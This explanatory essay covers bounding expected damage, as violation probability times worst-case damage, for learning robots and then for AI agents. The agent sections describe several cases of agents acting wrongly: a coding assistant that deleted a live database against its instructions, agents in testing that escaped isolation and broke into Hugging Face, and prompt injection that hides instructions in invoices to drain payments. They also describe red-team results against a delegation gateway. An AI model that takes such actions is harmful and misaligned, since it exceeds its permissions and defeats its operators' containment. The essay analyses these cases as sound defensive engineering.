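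Stranghöner and colleagues describe the contact force as provably bounded, but the proof assumes that the measured force at each step equals the force commanded one step earlier. The gears in *FORGE-plus* broke because those two forces differed. The collision results describe the force after it has settled, but a brittle part can break in the first few milliseconds, before the ceiling has dropped. Such parts need a separate limit on approach speed. The adaptive ceiling suits parts that tolerate a brief knock but not a long squeeze.

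### Damage that a torque or speed cap misses

Limiting motor torque doesn't limit the energy a falling tool gains from gravity. A 2-kilogram tool that falls one metre lands with about 20 joules. Under the contact model, the limit for the back of the hand is F²/(2k), or about half a joule, so the tool's energy is nearly 40 times the limit.

A low torque cap can even cause the fall. Holding 2 kilograms at a distance of 0.8 metres takes about 16 newton-metres. If the cap is 10, the arm sinks or drops its load, so lowering the cap from 20 to 10 can make the worst case worse. Held and colleagues assume that less torque means less damage, but this case is an exception. An engineer can avoid the problem with brakes or a counterweight, or by applying the cap only to torque beyond what is needed to hold up the arm and its load. The ISO standard has separate clauses on holding position and on loss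 of power.

Similarly, a compressed spring or pressurized hose can release its stored energy when the robot lets go, however slowly the arm is moving. The ISO standard also has a separate clause on hazardous energy.

The shape of the tool matters because skin responds to pressure as well as force. A push of 140 N spread over a square centimetre produces a pressure of 1.4 megapascals. The same push on a blade edge with an area of one square millimetre produces 140 megapascals. Control Design quotes a robot company's safety specialist who asks whether a force-limited robot would still be acceptable if it were handling a knife. DGUV's contact limits include pressure and apply to the tool and the workpiece as well as the arm. Neither force limits nor pressure limits cover a burn from a hot bolt.

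An unusually fragile object can break at a force that is safe for others of its kind. If the breaking forces of the simulated gears follow a normal distribution, they have no strict minimum, so no force ceiling above zero guarantees that a gear will survive. Mislabeling is a larger risk. *FORGE-plus* allows 100 N for a steel gear of the same shape, so a plastic gear labeled as steel would get a ceiling far above its breaking force. Rah and Oh did not test misleading descriptions.

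Measuring damage in money can give a firmer upper bound. One episode can break at most one gear, so d_max is the price of a gear regardless of the force, provided that nothing else is damaged as a result. If the gear only cracks, passes inspection and later fails inside a machine, the cost includes the damage to the machine. Inspecting or discarding every part that has been through a violation keeps d_max close to the price of the part.

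### When the cap is too tight

A cap below the force a task needs prevents the robot from finishing. He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, measured this in a simulation of a robot pushing a peg into a tilted hole. The policy receives a force limit as an input and learns to respect it, but nothing enforces the limit. At limits between 9.25 and 10 N, more than 98% of insertions succeeded without exceeding the limit. At 6.5 N the figure was 36.9%. At 5.5 N it was zero, even though most of the pegs still went in, so an enforced stop at that limit would have interrupted every one of those insertions.

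Near that boundary, small changes in the surroundings can raise the force enough to cause many failures. When He and Deng made the contact 25% stiffer, the share of insertions that succeeded within the limit fell from 85.8% to 32.5%. Although insertion is not a simple impact, the impact formula predicts only about 12% more force for that change.

Tight limits can also stop a robot from learning. In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) trained a simulated arm to polish a curved object. They limited its force, speed, position and orientation, and ended the episode whenever it crossed a limit. A standard learning algorithm failed under these conditions. Its initial random movements soon hit a limit, and it explored less than half of the path in the first 300,000 steps. Without the limits, it learned to polish, but more than 6,000 episodes included at least one violation.

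Cramer and colleagues' own method kept the limits and started from a simple hand-written controller. It gave the learned policy more influence only where several neural networks gave similar estimates of how good its actions were. In simulation, it learned the task with 56 failures. On a real arm, it polished well after eight hours of training and five failures. They offer no guarantee that failures will stay that low, but the comparison suggests that a cap too tight for a robot starting from random movements can work for one that starts with a reasonable controller.

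## Adjusting a torque limit while a robot learns

A severity cap that suits a robot's first attempts becomes needlessly low if the robot improves, and may become too high if it gets worse. Held and colleagues therefore recalculate the PR2's torque limit after every batch of episodes. They set worst-case damage equal to the torque limit T, so the requirement p × d_max ≤ D becomes p × T ≤ D, with D in newton-metres (N·m). The procedure is:

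1. Start with a torque limit below D, which keeps p × T within budget even if p = 1.
2. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, clipping every torque at T.
3. Update the policy using the results.
4. Measure p, the fraction of time steps in the batch with a violation.
5. Add an allowance Δ₁ for what a looser torque limit might add to p, and an allowance Δ₂ for what the policy update might add. The sum, p′, is the predicted violation probability.
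6. Set the torque limit to D / p′ and go back to step 2.

Suppose D = 0.5, the current limit is 1.8 N·m, and the arm violates its constraint in 10% of time steps. With allowances of 0.05 and 0.126, p′ = 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.126 = 0.276, and the new limit is 0.5 / 0.276, or about 1.81 N·m. If the arm violates the constraint in 20% of steps in the next batch, that batch is still within budget, since 0.2 × 1.81 is about 0.36. But with the same allowances, p′ rises to 0.376, so the limit drops to 1.33 N·m.

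### The allowance for a looser limit

The policy chooses torques partly at random so that the robot can discover better movements. For each joint, the neural network outputs a mean μ, and the controller draws a torque from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The controller then clips the torque to the range from −T to T.

Raising the limit makes no difference to draws inside the old range, because the controller already applied them in full. It affects only the draws outside, which have probability

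1 − F(T) + F(−T),

where F(x) is the probability that a draw is below x. Averaging this over the states the arm visited in the last batch gives Δ₁. For a joint with a mean of 0.5 N·m, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a limit of 1, about 4.8% of draws are above the limit and almost none are below −1, so Δ₁ is about 0.048.

The formula treats every changed torque as a new violation. If the limit rises from 1 to 1.05 N·m, a sampled torque of 2 N·m that used to be reduced to 1 is now reduced to 1.05. Such a small change will rarely tilt the cup, but the formula counts it as a full violation. Held and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative.

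The formula covers a single torque, but the PR2's arm has seven joints. If each joint independently had a 4.8% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one did would be 29%. The paper does not explain how it combines the joints.

Early in training, the limit may be so low that most draws exceed it. With p = 0.6 and Δ₁ = 0.9, p′ is 1.626, but a probability can't exceed 1. If D is 0.5, the rule then sets the limit at 0.31 N·m. Capping p′ at 1 would raise the limit to 0.5 N·m without weakening the guarantee, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

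### The allowance for a changed policy

It is hard to predict how changing a neural network's parameters will affect its actions. Held and colleagues avoid this problem by using Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO keeps the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the old and new action distributions below a limit δ. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

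For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, the KL divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²). Setting this equal to δ gives the largest shift in the mean:

|μ₁ − μ₂| = σ√(2δ).

With δ = 0.05, the mean torque can shift by about 0.316σ. The two bell curves cross halfway between their means, at a distance of σ√(δ/2) from each. The area under both curves, their overlap, is therefore

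A = 2Φ(−√(δ/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For δ = 0.05, √(δ/2) is about 0.158, so A is about 0.874. The remaining probability, 1 − A ≈ 0.126, has moved from some torques to others. If all of it moves from safe actions to unsafe ones, p rises by 0.126, so this is Δ₂.

The mean and standard deviation cancel out, so Δ₂ depends only on δ. As long as the KL limit stays at 0.05, the algorithm adds the same 0.126 in every round, however much the policy has changed. As a result, even an arm that never violates its constraint has a predicted violation probability p′ of at least 0.126, and its torque limit can't exceed D / 0.126, or about 8D.

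| KL limit δ | Largest shift in mean torque | Δ₂ | Highest torque limit for D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14σ | 0.056 | 8.9 N·m |
| 0.05 | 0.32σ | 0.126 | 4.0 N·m |
| 0.2 | 0.63σ | 0.248 | 2.0 N·m |

A larger KL limit δ lets the robot learn faster but lowers the highest torque it can ever use. For small δ, the allowance is roughly √(δ/π), so halving the allowance requires reducing δ to a quarter of its value.

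In the simulated experiments, D was 0.5 and the highest torque limit was 3 N·m. The damage bound alone would allow a violation probability of up to 0.167 at 3 N·m. Subtracting 0.126 leaves only 0.041 for p and Δ₁ together.

The calculation also assumes that σ stays about the same after an update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses Pinsker's inequality, which doesn't need this assumption. It limits the total probability that an update can shift between actions to √(δ/2), which is 0.158 for δ = 0.05. With that allowance, running at 3 N·m would leave less than 0.009 for p and Δ₁.

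Held and colleagues also limit how fast the torque limit can rise, to at most 5% per round. Going from 0.1 to 3 N·m therefore takes at least 70 rounds. With five ten-second episodes per round, that is about 58 minutes of movement, even for a robot that makes no mistakes.

### Results in simulation

Held and colleagues first trained the policy in a simulator, with a KL limit of 0.01 and 50 episodes per batch. They varied the torque limit during training and gave its current value to the network as an input, so the policy could learn different behaviour for different limits. This made later learning faster, but the safety rule doesn't depend on it.

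They then moved the policy to a second simulated arm. Its masses and damping were 10 to 100 times lower than the first arm's, and its moments of inertia (how strongly its parts resist turning) were ten times lower. For this stage they raised the KL limit to 0.05 and cut the batch to five episodes so that the policy would adapt quickly. The torque limit started at 0.1 N·m. They ran each version of the method five times with different random seeds.

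With a fixed limit of 3 N·m, the arm often violated its constraint at first, and p × T was far too high. The adjustable limit kept p × T below 0.5. This was partly guaranteed, since p × T can't exceed 0.1 when T is 0.1. Once T has risen above D, staying within the budget depends on keeping p low, which is a harder test.

To test whether both allowances were necessary, the researchers removed Δ₁ alone, Δ₂ alone, and both together. All three reduced versions exceeded the threshold, while the full method stayed below it.

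The version without allowances failed because it set the limit at exactly D / p, so any increase in p in the next batch, even one due to chance, broke the budget. The experiment shows that the arm needed a margin. It doesn't show that the formulas predict changes in p accurately, since Δ₂ is a constant and other margins might have worked equally well. The paper doesn't report how each p′ compared with the violation rate in the following batch, which would test the predictions directly.

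Held and colleagues also tried four values of D, and in this test some runs with small batches exceeded the threshold. A lucky batch can make p look too low, which leads the algorithm to set the next torque limit too high. An upper confidence limit on p would reduce this risk, but with only five episodes per batch the torque limit would rise much more slowly.

### The real arm and the almonds

The real PR2 had much more friction than the simulated one. A motor must overcome static friction before a joint moves, so Held and colleagues started with a limit of 1.8 N·m and increased every torque the policy chose by 30%. They also halved the variance of the random draws to avoid accidental unsafe movements, and set D to 1.3. In three training runs with different random seeds, p × T stayed below 1.3.

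These settings break the algorithm's first rule, which requires a starting limit below D. If the real arm had violated its constraint at every time step, p × T would have been 1.8, above the threshold of 1.3. The first batch could stay within the threshold only if p was at most 1.3 / 1.8, or about 0.72. The arm met this condition, but the algorithm couldn't guarantee that in advance.

Friction is another reason to doubt that worst-case damage is proportional to the torque limit. Suppose a joint needs 1.5 N·m to start moving. A limit of 1.8 N·m leaves 0.3 N·m to accelerate the arm. Raising the limit by 5%, to 1.89 N·m, leaves 0.39 N·m, which is 30% more. The algorithm would treat this as a 5% increase in worst-case damage.

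The paper plots p × T as "expected damage", both in simulation and on the real robot. This is the damage bound under the assumed damage law. The plots show whether the algorithm lowers the torque limit enough when violations become more common, but they don't depend on how many almonds a violation at 1.8 N·m actually spills.

Only the almond test measured damage. The researchers filled the cup, ran the arm for 10,000 time steps (8.3 minutes) and counted the almonds that fell out. Over five repeats, the arm spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with their method and 18.2 without torque limits. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

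This is good evidence that the method reduced spills by more than half compared with unrestricted torque, but it isn't clear how much the repeated adjustment contributed. Any low torque limit might have had a similar effect, and a third condition with the limit fixed at 1.8 N·m would have helped to separate the two explanations. The paper also doesn't report how well the arm swirled the cup in each condition, which matters because an arm that barely moves spills very little.

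The test also did not check whether damage stayed within a budget. The average of 7.8 almonds is about 0.0008 per time step, but the experiment had no threshold in almonds to compare it with.

### Small changes that add up

Both allowances compare what the old and new policies would do in the same states. But the new policy can also take the arm into states the old one never reached. Held and colleagues recognize this and use the states from the previous batch to approximate those the new policy will visit. They introduce the 5% restriction on torque increases to keep the visited states similar from one round to the next.

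The approximation can fail even when each action changes very little. An update at the KL limit may shift the mean torque by 0.316σ, which is hard to notice in a single step because the random variation is larger. If the shift is in the same direction at every step of a 200-step episode, it adds up to about 63σ. The random draws partly cancel, and if they are independent, the standard deviation of their total is only √200 × σ ≈ 14σ. The old and new distributions overlap by 87% for a single torque, but by only about 2.5% for the total over an episode.

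Suppose this drift eventually tilts the cup too far during the second half of every episode. An arm that had no violations now has p = 0.5, although the algorithm allowed for an increase of only 0.126 from the policy update. At 3 N·m, p × T would be 1.5, three times the threshold in the simulation. A policy that observes the tilt and corrects it will usually cancel some of the drift, which may be why the simulated runs with larger batches stayed within budget. But the formula doesn't include this correction, so it can't guarantee that the correction will happen.

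Achiam and colleagues prove that if a fraction x of the probability moves between actions, on average, then at most γx / (1 − γ) moves between visited states. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each time step relative to the one before. The 2017 robot experiments used γ = 0.95, which makes the multiplier 19. With x = 0.126, the limit is about 2.4, which is useless because the fraction can't exceed 1. To guarantee that no more than 10% of the probability moves between states, the KL limit would have to be about 0.00009 instead of 0.05, which would probably make learning too slow to be practical.

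In the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues propose, the constraint applies to the policy update itself. Using data from the old policy, it estimates the reward and cost of possible new policies, and selects the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within budget. A KL limit keeps the new policy close to the old one so that the estimates remain useful. The researchers criticize the assumptions in the torque-limit paper for restricting where it applies, although they don't specify which ones. (Held is an author of both papers.)

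Their method can also exceed its budget after an update. The proven limit on the excess is

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the settings in their experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this is about 5,600ε. The cost budgets in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10, so the guarantee is very loose unless ε is tiny. Their simulated robots still learned within their budgets most of the time, so the typical error is much smaller than the proven maximum. The approach remains in use, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also estimates a new policy's cost from the old policy's data within a KL limit.

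### When a lower limit causes more violations

Held and colleagues use the same formula for Δ₁ when the torque limit falls. They consider this conservative, because a lower limit can't introduce torques that the arm couldn't already produce. But it can remove torques the arm needs to correct a mistake. A tilted cup may stay tilted for longer because the arm is too weak to straighten it, which may raise p.

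This can leave the robot stuck at a low torque limit. Suppose the arm needs at least 1 N·m to correct a tilt reliably. It violates its constraint in 20% of steps when the limit is above 1 N·m and in 80% when the limit is below that. Take D = 0.5 and, for simplicity, Δ₁ = 0.

| Starting point | p | p′ | Torque limit under the rule | p × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enough to correct a tilt | 0.2 | 0.326 | 1.53 N·m | 0.31 |
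| Too weak to correct a tilt | 0.8 | 0.926 | 0.54 N·m | 0.43 |

Both rows are stable if the policy doesn't improve. An arm that starts at 0.1 N·m rises to 0.54 and stays there, because its frequent violations prevent the limit from rising to 1. At 1.53 N·m it would violate the constraint a quarter as often and have a lower damage bound. The algorithm stays within the damage threshold in both cases, but it cannot find the better one.

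Because of friction, the real PR2's arm needed a substantial torque to move at all, so the researchers couldn't start at the low limit that their guarantee required. One remedy is to measure p at several torque limits in a place where violations are harmless, and then start at the lowest limit that gives the robot enough control. This test helps show how strong the arm is, even if it can't reproduce everything the robot will meet later.

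### Checking each action instead

Robots that learn to choose joint torques directly have become less common. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), researchers trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real arm, but every torque policy for a pushing task was too jerky or aggressive to run safely. Zhang and colleagues report that most learning methods for contact tasks now output target positions, forces or stiffness settings, which a conventional controller turns into torques. The 2017 rule could still adjust a speed limit for such a robot, but predicting p after each update would be just as difficult.

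Some recent methods avoid that prediction by checking each action just before the robot takes it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that performs poorly but keeps the expected cost of an episode within a budget. A second policy learns to do better. Before each of its actions, the system adds up

- the cost so far in the episode, and
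- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and follows the cautious policy from then on.

If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. The model predicts a further cost of 3 and adds 2 because it is uncertain about this part of the track. The total is 11, so the robot doesn't take the proposed action. (The actual method also gives less weight to later costs.)

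The check uses the robot's current state, so it doesn't matter how far the learning policy has moved from its previous version. The check has no fixed allowance like the 0.126 in the torque rule, and its uncertainty margin can shrink as the robot collects data.

The learning policy practises in a model of the world built from that data. A practice run ends whenever the check would trigger, and the policy then receives a reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. The learning policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the check when it can safely earn more by continuing.

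Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs, the car eventually earned about twice the cautious policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within budget throughout learning.

The guarantee depends on the cautious policy being safe under every model of the car consistent with the available data, whereas Held and colleagues wanted a method that could start without a safe policy. The proof also assumes that the true dynamics lie within the model's uncertainty bounds. In practice, the researchers estimate those bounds from disagreement among several neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way. The race car experiment is encouraging, but five runs with one car can't rule out such errors.

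In a similar experiment with a race car, Vignola and colleagues limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions. This energy is a closer measure of actual damage than p × T, because a car that brushes a tyre loses less energy than one that hits it at full speed. Their method requires a new policy to meet the limit under several models of the car. Its policies met the limit throughout three training runs, while the car lost more energy during training with a version that used only the models' average prediction.

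*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a separate recovery policy to prevent them. On a real Franka robot arm, this reduced failures that required human intervention by an average of 73.1% over three tasks, compared with a method without such protection. Each training run lasted only 50 episodes. The failure model and recovery policy don't change during this training, so they may become less reliable as the main policy moves away from the behaviour they learned from.

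Li and colleagues' method reduces the number of failures but doesn't limit the damage from those that remain. In their longer simulated tests, about 880 to 3,400 episodes per task still ended in failure. An adjustable torque limit could complement such methods. Preventing more failures lowers p, so the operator could allow more torque under the same damage threshold.

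## Using the bound for software agents and advanced AI models

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by sending email, editing a database or paying a bill. The bound applies most naturally to a single task. The violation probability p is the chance that the agent takes at least one forbidden action during a task, and d_max is the most damage the agent can do in such a task under the limits in force.

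A robot's d_max depends largely on its strength and speed, while a software agent's depends on what it has permission to access or change, how much it can spend, whether anyone can undo the result, and its *blast radius*, meaning the accounts, records, systems or money that its actions can reach. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The instructions may have lowered p, but they didn't lower d_max. Lowering d_max required removing the agent's permission to delete the database or keeping a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

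Agents also face deliberate attacks. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or invoice, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator whose agent reads messages from strangers should therefore put much of their effort into lowering d_max.

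### A payment agent with two limits

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers from an account holding $300,000. Each task is a batch of invoices, and the bank rejects any single payment above $500. The company estimates the violation probability p at 0.001 and accepts expected damage of $2 per task.

Setting d_max at $500, which would give a bound of $0.50, would be a mistake because the cap applies to each payment, while p and D apply to each task. A hidden instruction in one invoice could make the agent send $500 to the same account 600 times, until no money is left. If a task can include up to n payments and the cap is c, the worst case is n × c, and the cap does not limit n.

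A cumulative budget B solves this. The payment system adds up everything the agent has paid during the task and refuses any payment that would take the total above B. The worst case is then n × c or B, whichever is lower.

| Limits in force | Most that one task can lose | p × d_max |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | $300,000 | $300 |
| $500 per payment, at most 100 payments | $50,000 | $50 |
| $500 per payment, $2,000 per task | $2,000 | $2 |

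Only the last arrangement meets the threshold. The cap on single payments is still useful, because stealing $2,000 takes four payments instead of one, and someone who notices the first may be able to stop the rest. That lowers the average loss, but it lowers d_max only if the system guarantees a pause long enough for someone to step in.

The payment system has to deduct each amount from the budget before it sends the money. If $500 remains and the agent requests two $500 payments at the same moment, both might pass a check that counts only completed payments. If the agent hands parts of the task to other agents, they must share one budget instead of each getting a copy.

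An attacker can also trigger more tasks by hiding the same instruction in more batches. At a loss of $2,000 per batch, 150 batches would empty the account. A daily budget of $20,000 across all tasks limits the day's loss to that amount, whatever p is. Ordinary payments also count towards the budget, so on a busy day staff would have to approve some invoices by hand.

Recovering money after a fraud usually lowers mean severity but not d_max. Even if the bank recovers 80% of stolen payments on average, it may recover nothing in a particular case, so the company can subtract from d_max only what it is certain to recover.

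Finally, a budget can't prevent harmful actions that require no spending by the agent. For example, if the agent can edit suppliers' bank details, a single change could divert an $80,000 payment that another system sends next month. The company has to remove that permission or count the diverted payment in d_max.

### Budgets for agents that delegate

An agent may split its task among sub-agents, which may delegate in turn. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, limits what each of them can access. A gateway outside the language model checks every tool call, so the limits still apply if the model is manipulated.

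Each agent has a scope, which lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, along with forbidden combinations of actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files or to send external email, but not to do both in one session. When an agent delegates, the gateway gives the sub-agent only the permissions that its parent has and its own role allows. The sub-agent also inherits every forbidden combination.

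A budget further limits the chain by setting ceilings on the number of levels of delegation, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. These ceilings can fall from one level to the next but never rise.

Muruaga measures blast radius on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how many people or systems an action affects (40%), how hard it is to undo (40%) and how sensitive the data are (20%). His illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.88 for a production database. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in the agent's scope and has a score that fits within the remaining budget.

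Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 0.9. By default, each sub-agent gets 70% of the ceiling of the agent above it, so the second agent has 0.63 and the third has about 0.44. If the chain has already used 0.14, the third agent has 0.30 left, which is enough to edit a calendar entry but not the shared document.

Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach can't grow from one level to the next. The sub-agent's scope is part of its parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and it starts with everything its parent has already used counted against it. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent therefore gains no more reach than the parent had. The proof assumes that

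- the gateway narrows the scope at every handover,
- it counts blast radius cumulatively along the chain, and
- each resource has the same score at every level.

The threat model also rules out attackers who compromise the gateway, forge its signatures or operate across sessions.

This containment result doesn't supply a d_max in dollars, because the scores aren't proportional to damage. Seven calendar edits use 0.98 of the budget, so a ceiling high enough to allow them is also high enough to allow one attack on the production database, if the database is in scope. Muruaga also leaves other tools to check the details of each call, which would include the amount of a payment, so the payment agent would still need both of its dollar limits. Because the theorem concerns a single chain, an agent that starts ten sub-agents in parallel needs a shared record of what they use.

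To test the system, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate step, the test inserted the attacker's tool call directly. The test covered 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The defence reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money to outsiders from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulations, such as changing a scheduled payment.

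These rates apply only when the model is compromised. If attackers take control in 1% of tasks and 12.1% of their manipulations get through, p for manipulation is about 0.0012.

The defence did worse against attacks that need only one permitted action. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, it blocked all 544 data thefts, but 60.4% of the 510 direct attacks succeeded. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. An attacker can also have the agent read a file in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway keeps a separate history for each session.

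The limits made agents somewhat less useful. The share of AgentDojo tasks they completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

### When isolation fails

Operators often count on isolation to keep d_max low. They run an agent on machines with no connection to outside networks and assume it can damage only those machines. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated.

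If the operator of such a test had set d_max to the cost of rebuilding the test machines, it would have left out any harm to an outside company. Isolation caps the damage only if it holds, so the bound needs the extra term for failed caps. Suppose the test machines cost $10,000 to rebuild and p is 0.1 per test, which makes the simple bound $1,000. If an agent escapes in one test out of 10,000 and then does an average of $50 million in damage beyond the cap, escapes add $5,000. Escapes then account for five-sixths of the $6,000 total, even though most operators would never see one.

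It is hard to show that escapes are that rare. About 30,000 independent tests without an escape would support an upper limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only for the agents tested. A more capable agent may find an escape route that earlier ones missed.

### Scoring agents by how often and how badly they fail

An operator choosing between models would like to compare both factors of the bound. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general tasks such as browsing the web and handling files. They also used τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk, but only the 26 tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

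A language model, GPT-4o, then read the records and looked for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × mean severity,

where a violation has a severity of 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. A task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one.

A hypothetical agent commits violations in 8 of 100 tasks, six of low severity (0.25), one of medium (0.5) and one of high (1). The mean severity is (6 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1) / 8 = 0.375, so the score is 1 − 0.08 × 0.375 = 0.97. The damage bound would use the maximum severity of 1 instead of the mean. The score would then be 1 − P(violation) = 0.92, which is the compliance rate, the share of tasks without a violation.

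That change discards all information about severity. A second agent with three violations in 100 tasks, all of high severity, also has a safety score of 0.97, but its compliance rate is 0.97 too. The second agent looks better by compliance rate, even though it commits three severe violations and the first commits one.

The maximum weight is the top of a rating scale, so it isn't a real d_max either. It stays at 1 whether the agent can spend $200 or $2 million. The weights are also debatable. GPT-4o rates severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the scoring formula gives those ratings a weight of only 0.5.

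Newer models generally broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company had the best compliance. Compliance improved more than overall reliability, which rose only slightly over two years. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model.

These results don't give an operator a usable p for the payment agent. Rabanser and colleagues didn't include deliberate attacks, and they acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises its own reliability problems. The samples are also small. If a model had no violations in 130 attempts at the τ-bench tasks, the 95% upper limit on p would be 2.3% if all the attempts were independent. If repeated attempts at the same task add no information, there are only 26 independent results, and the limit would be 10.9%.

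Rabanser and colleagues average their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, but leave safety out and treat it as a hard constraint. They argue that an average could hide rare disasters, for example if an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

Keeping the safety score separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score is an average. The agent in the paper's example would score 0.99. (The paper credits the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to treating risk as a product.) An operator should also look at the number of high-severity violations and what the agent had permission to do when it committed them.

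### Harm that nobody can undo

A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its blast radius.

Suppose the payment agent makes a harmful change in one in 1,000 tasks, and the change costs up to $400 for each supplier affected. If the agent can reach 50 suppliers, expected damage is at most 0.001 × $400 × 50 = $20 per task. Separating severity from blast radius is useful because different limits control them. A lower payment cap reduces the loss per supplier, while access to fewer accounts reduces the number of suppliers affected.

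This calculation doesn't underestimate expected damage because it uses the maximum for the last two factors. The product of averages was too low in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation because an attack worsens all three factors at once. The simulation's parameters are illustrative, so it shows the direction of the error but not its size for a real agent.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that irreversible harm calls for prevention. Recovery can't undo such harm, and they assume that review can't intercept irreversible actions. Therefore, if an operator sets a strict enough limit on the worst outcomes, no amount of detection or recovery can meet it.

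The argument depends heavily on that assumption. It holds for an email containing customer records, since finding the message in a log a minute later doesn't undo the disclosure. A bank transfer that waits for a person's approval is different because the review happens before the money leaves. Controls on irreversible actions therefore have to work before the action takes effect, either by removing the permission or by holding the action until someone has checked it.

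Removing a permission also gives longer-lasting protection than monitoring its use. Nagaraj and Lee model attackers and defenders whose AI systems both improve over time. In their model, deleting a dangerous ability protects against attackers of any skill level, while detection has to improve as they do. This is a good reason to prefer lowering d_max to lowering p where both are possible, although a more capable agent may still find another way to do the same damage.

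A budget for one agent doesn't limit the total loss when many organizations use the same model. If 20 companies each run the payment agent with a daily budget of $20,000, a fault in the shared model could cost them $400,000 in one day. Adding more companies doesn't spread this risk, because the fault affects them all. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting how much the financial system depends on any one model before anything goes wrong.

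### Harms without a known maximum

The company can get the payment agent's d_max from a budget. There is no such figure for a model that might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The developer can restrict access to the model but can't control what an attacker does with its answers. The only certain ceiling on the number of deaths is the world's population, about 8 billion. With that as d_max, keeping the bound below one expected death per year would require a yearly violation probability below one in 8 billion, which no test could establish.

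Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss limits that don't need a maximum for the damage. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. For example, a company might require that its model raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by no more than a set number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that requires the company to add safety measures if its model has it.

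Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the steps by which an ability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit. They recommend that release decisions rely mainly on the capability threshold, because abilities are easier to test than risks. Risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them.

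A single risk threshold doesn't limit expected harm. Suppose the yearly probability of an event that kills 50 or more people may not exceed one in 10,000. An event that kills 50 million could have that probability, which would mean 5,000 expected deaths per year. Regulators can avoid this by setting lower probability limits for deadlier events. Koessler and colleagues note that rules about deaths in other industries usually combine several pairs of likelihood and severity.

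For example, let the yearly probability of N or more deaths be at most 0.005/N. The limit is still one in 10,000 for 50 deaths, but it falls as N rises. Events with at least 50 deaths then contribute at most

0.005 + 0.005 × ln(8 billion / 50) ≈ 0.1

expected deaths per year, even though the worst case is 8 billion. The difficulty is in the evidence. Someone would have to show that an event with a billion deaths has a yearly probability below five in a trillion.

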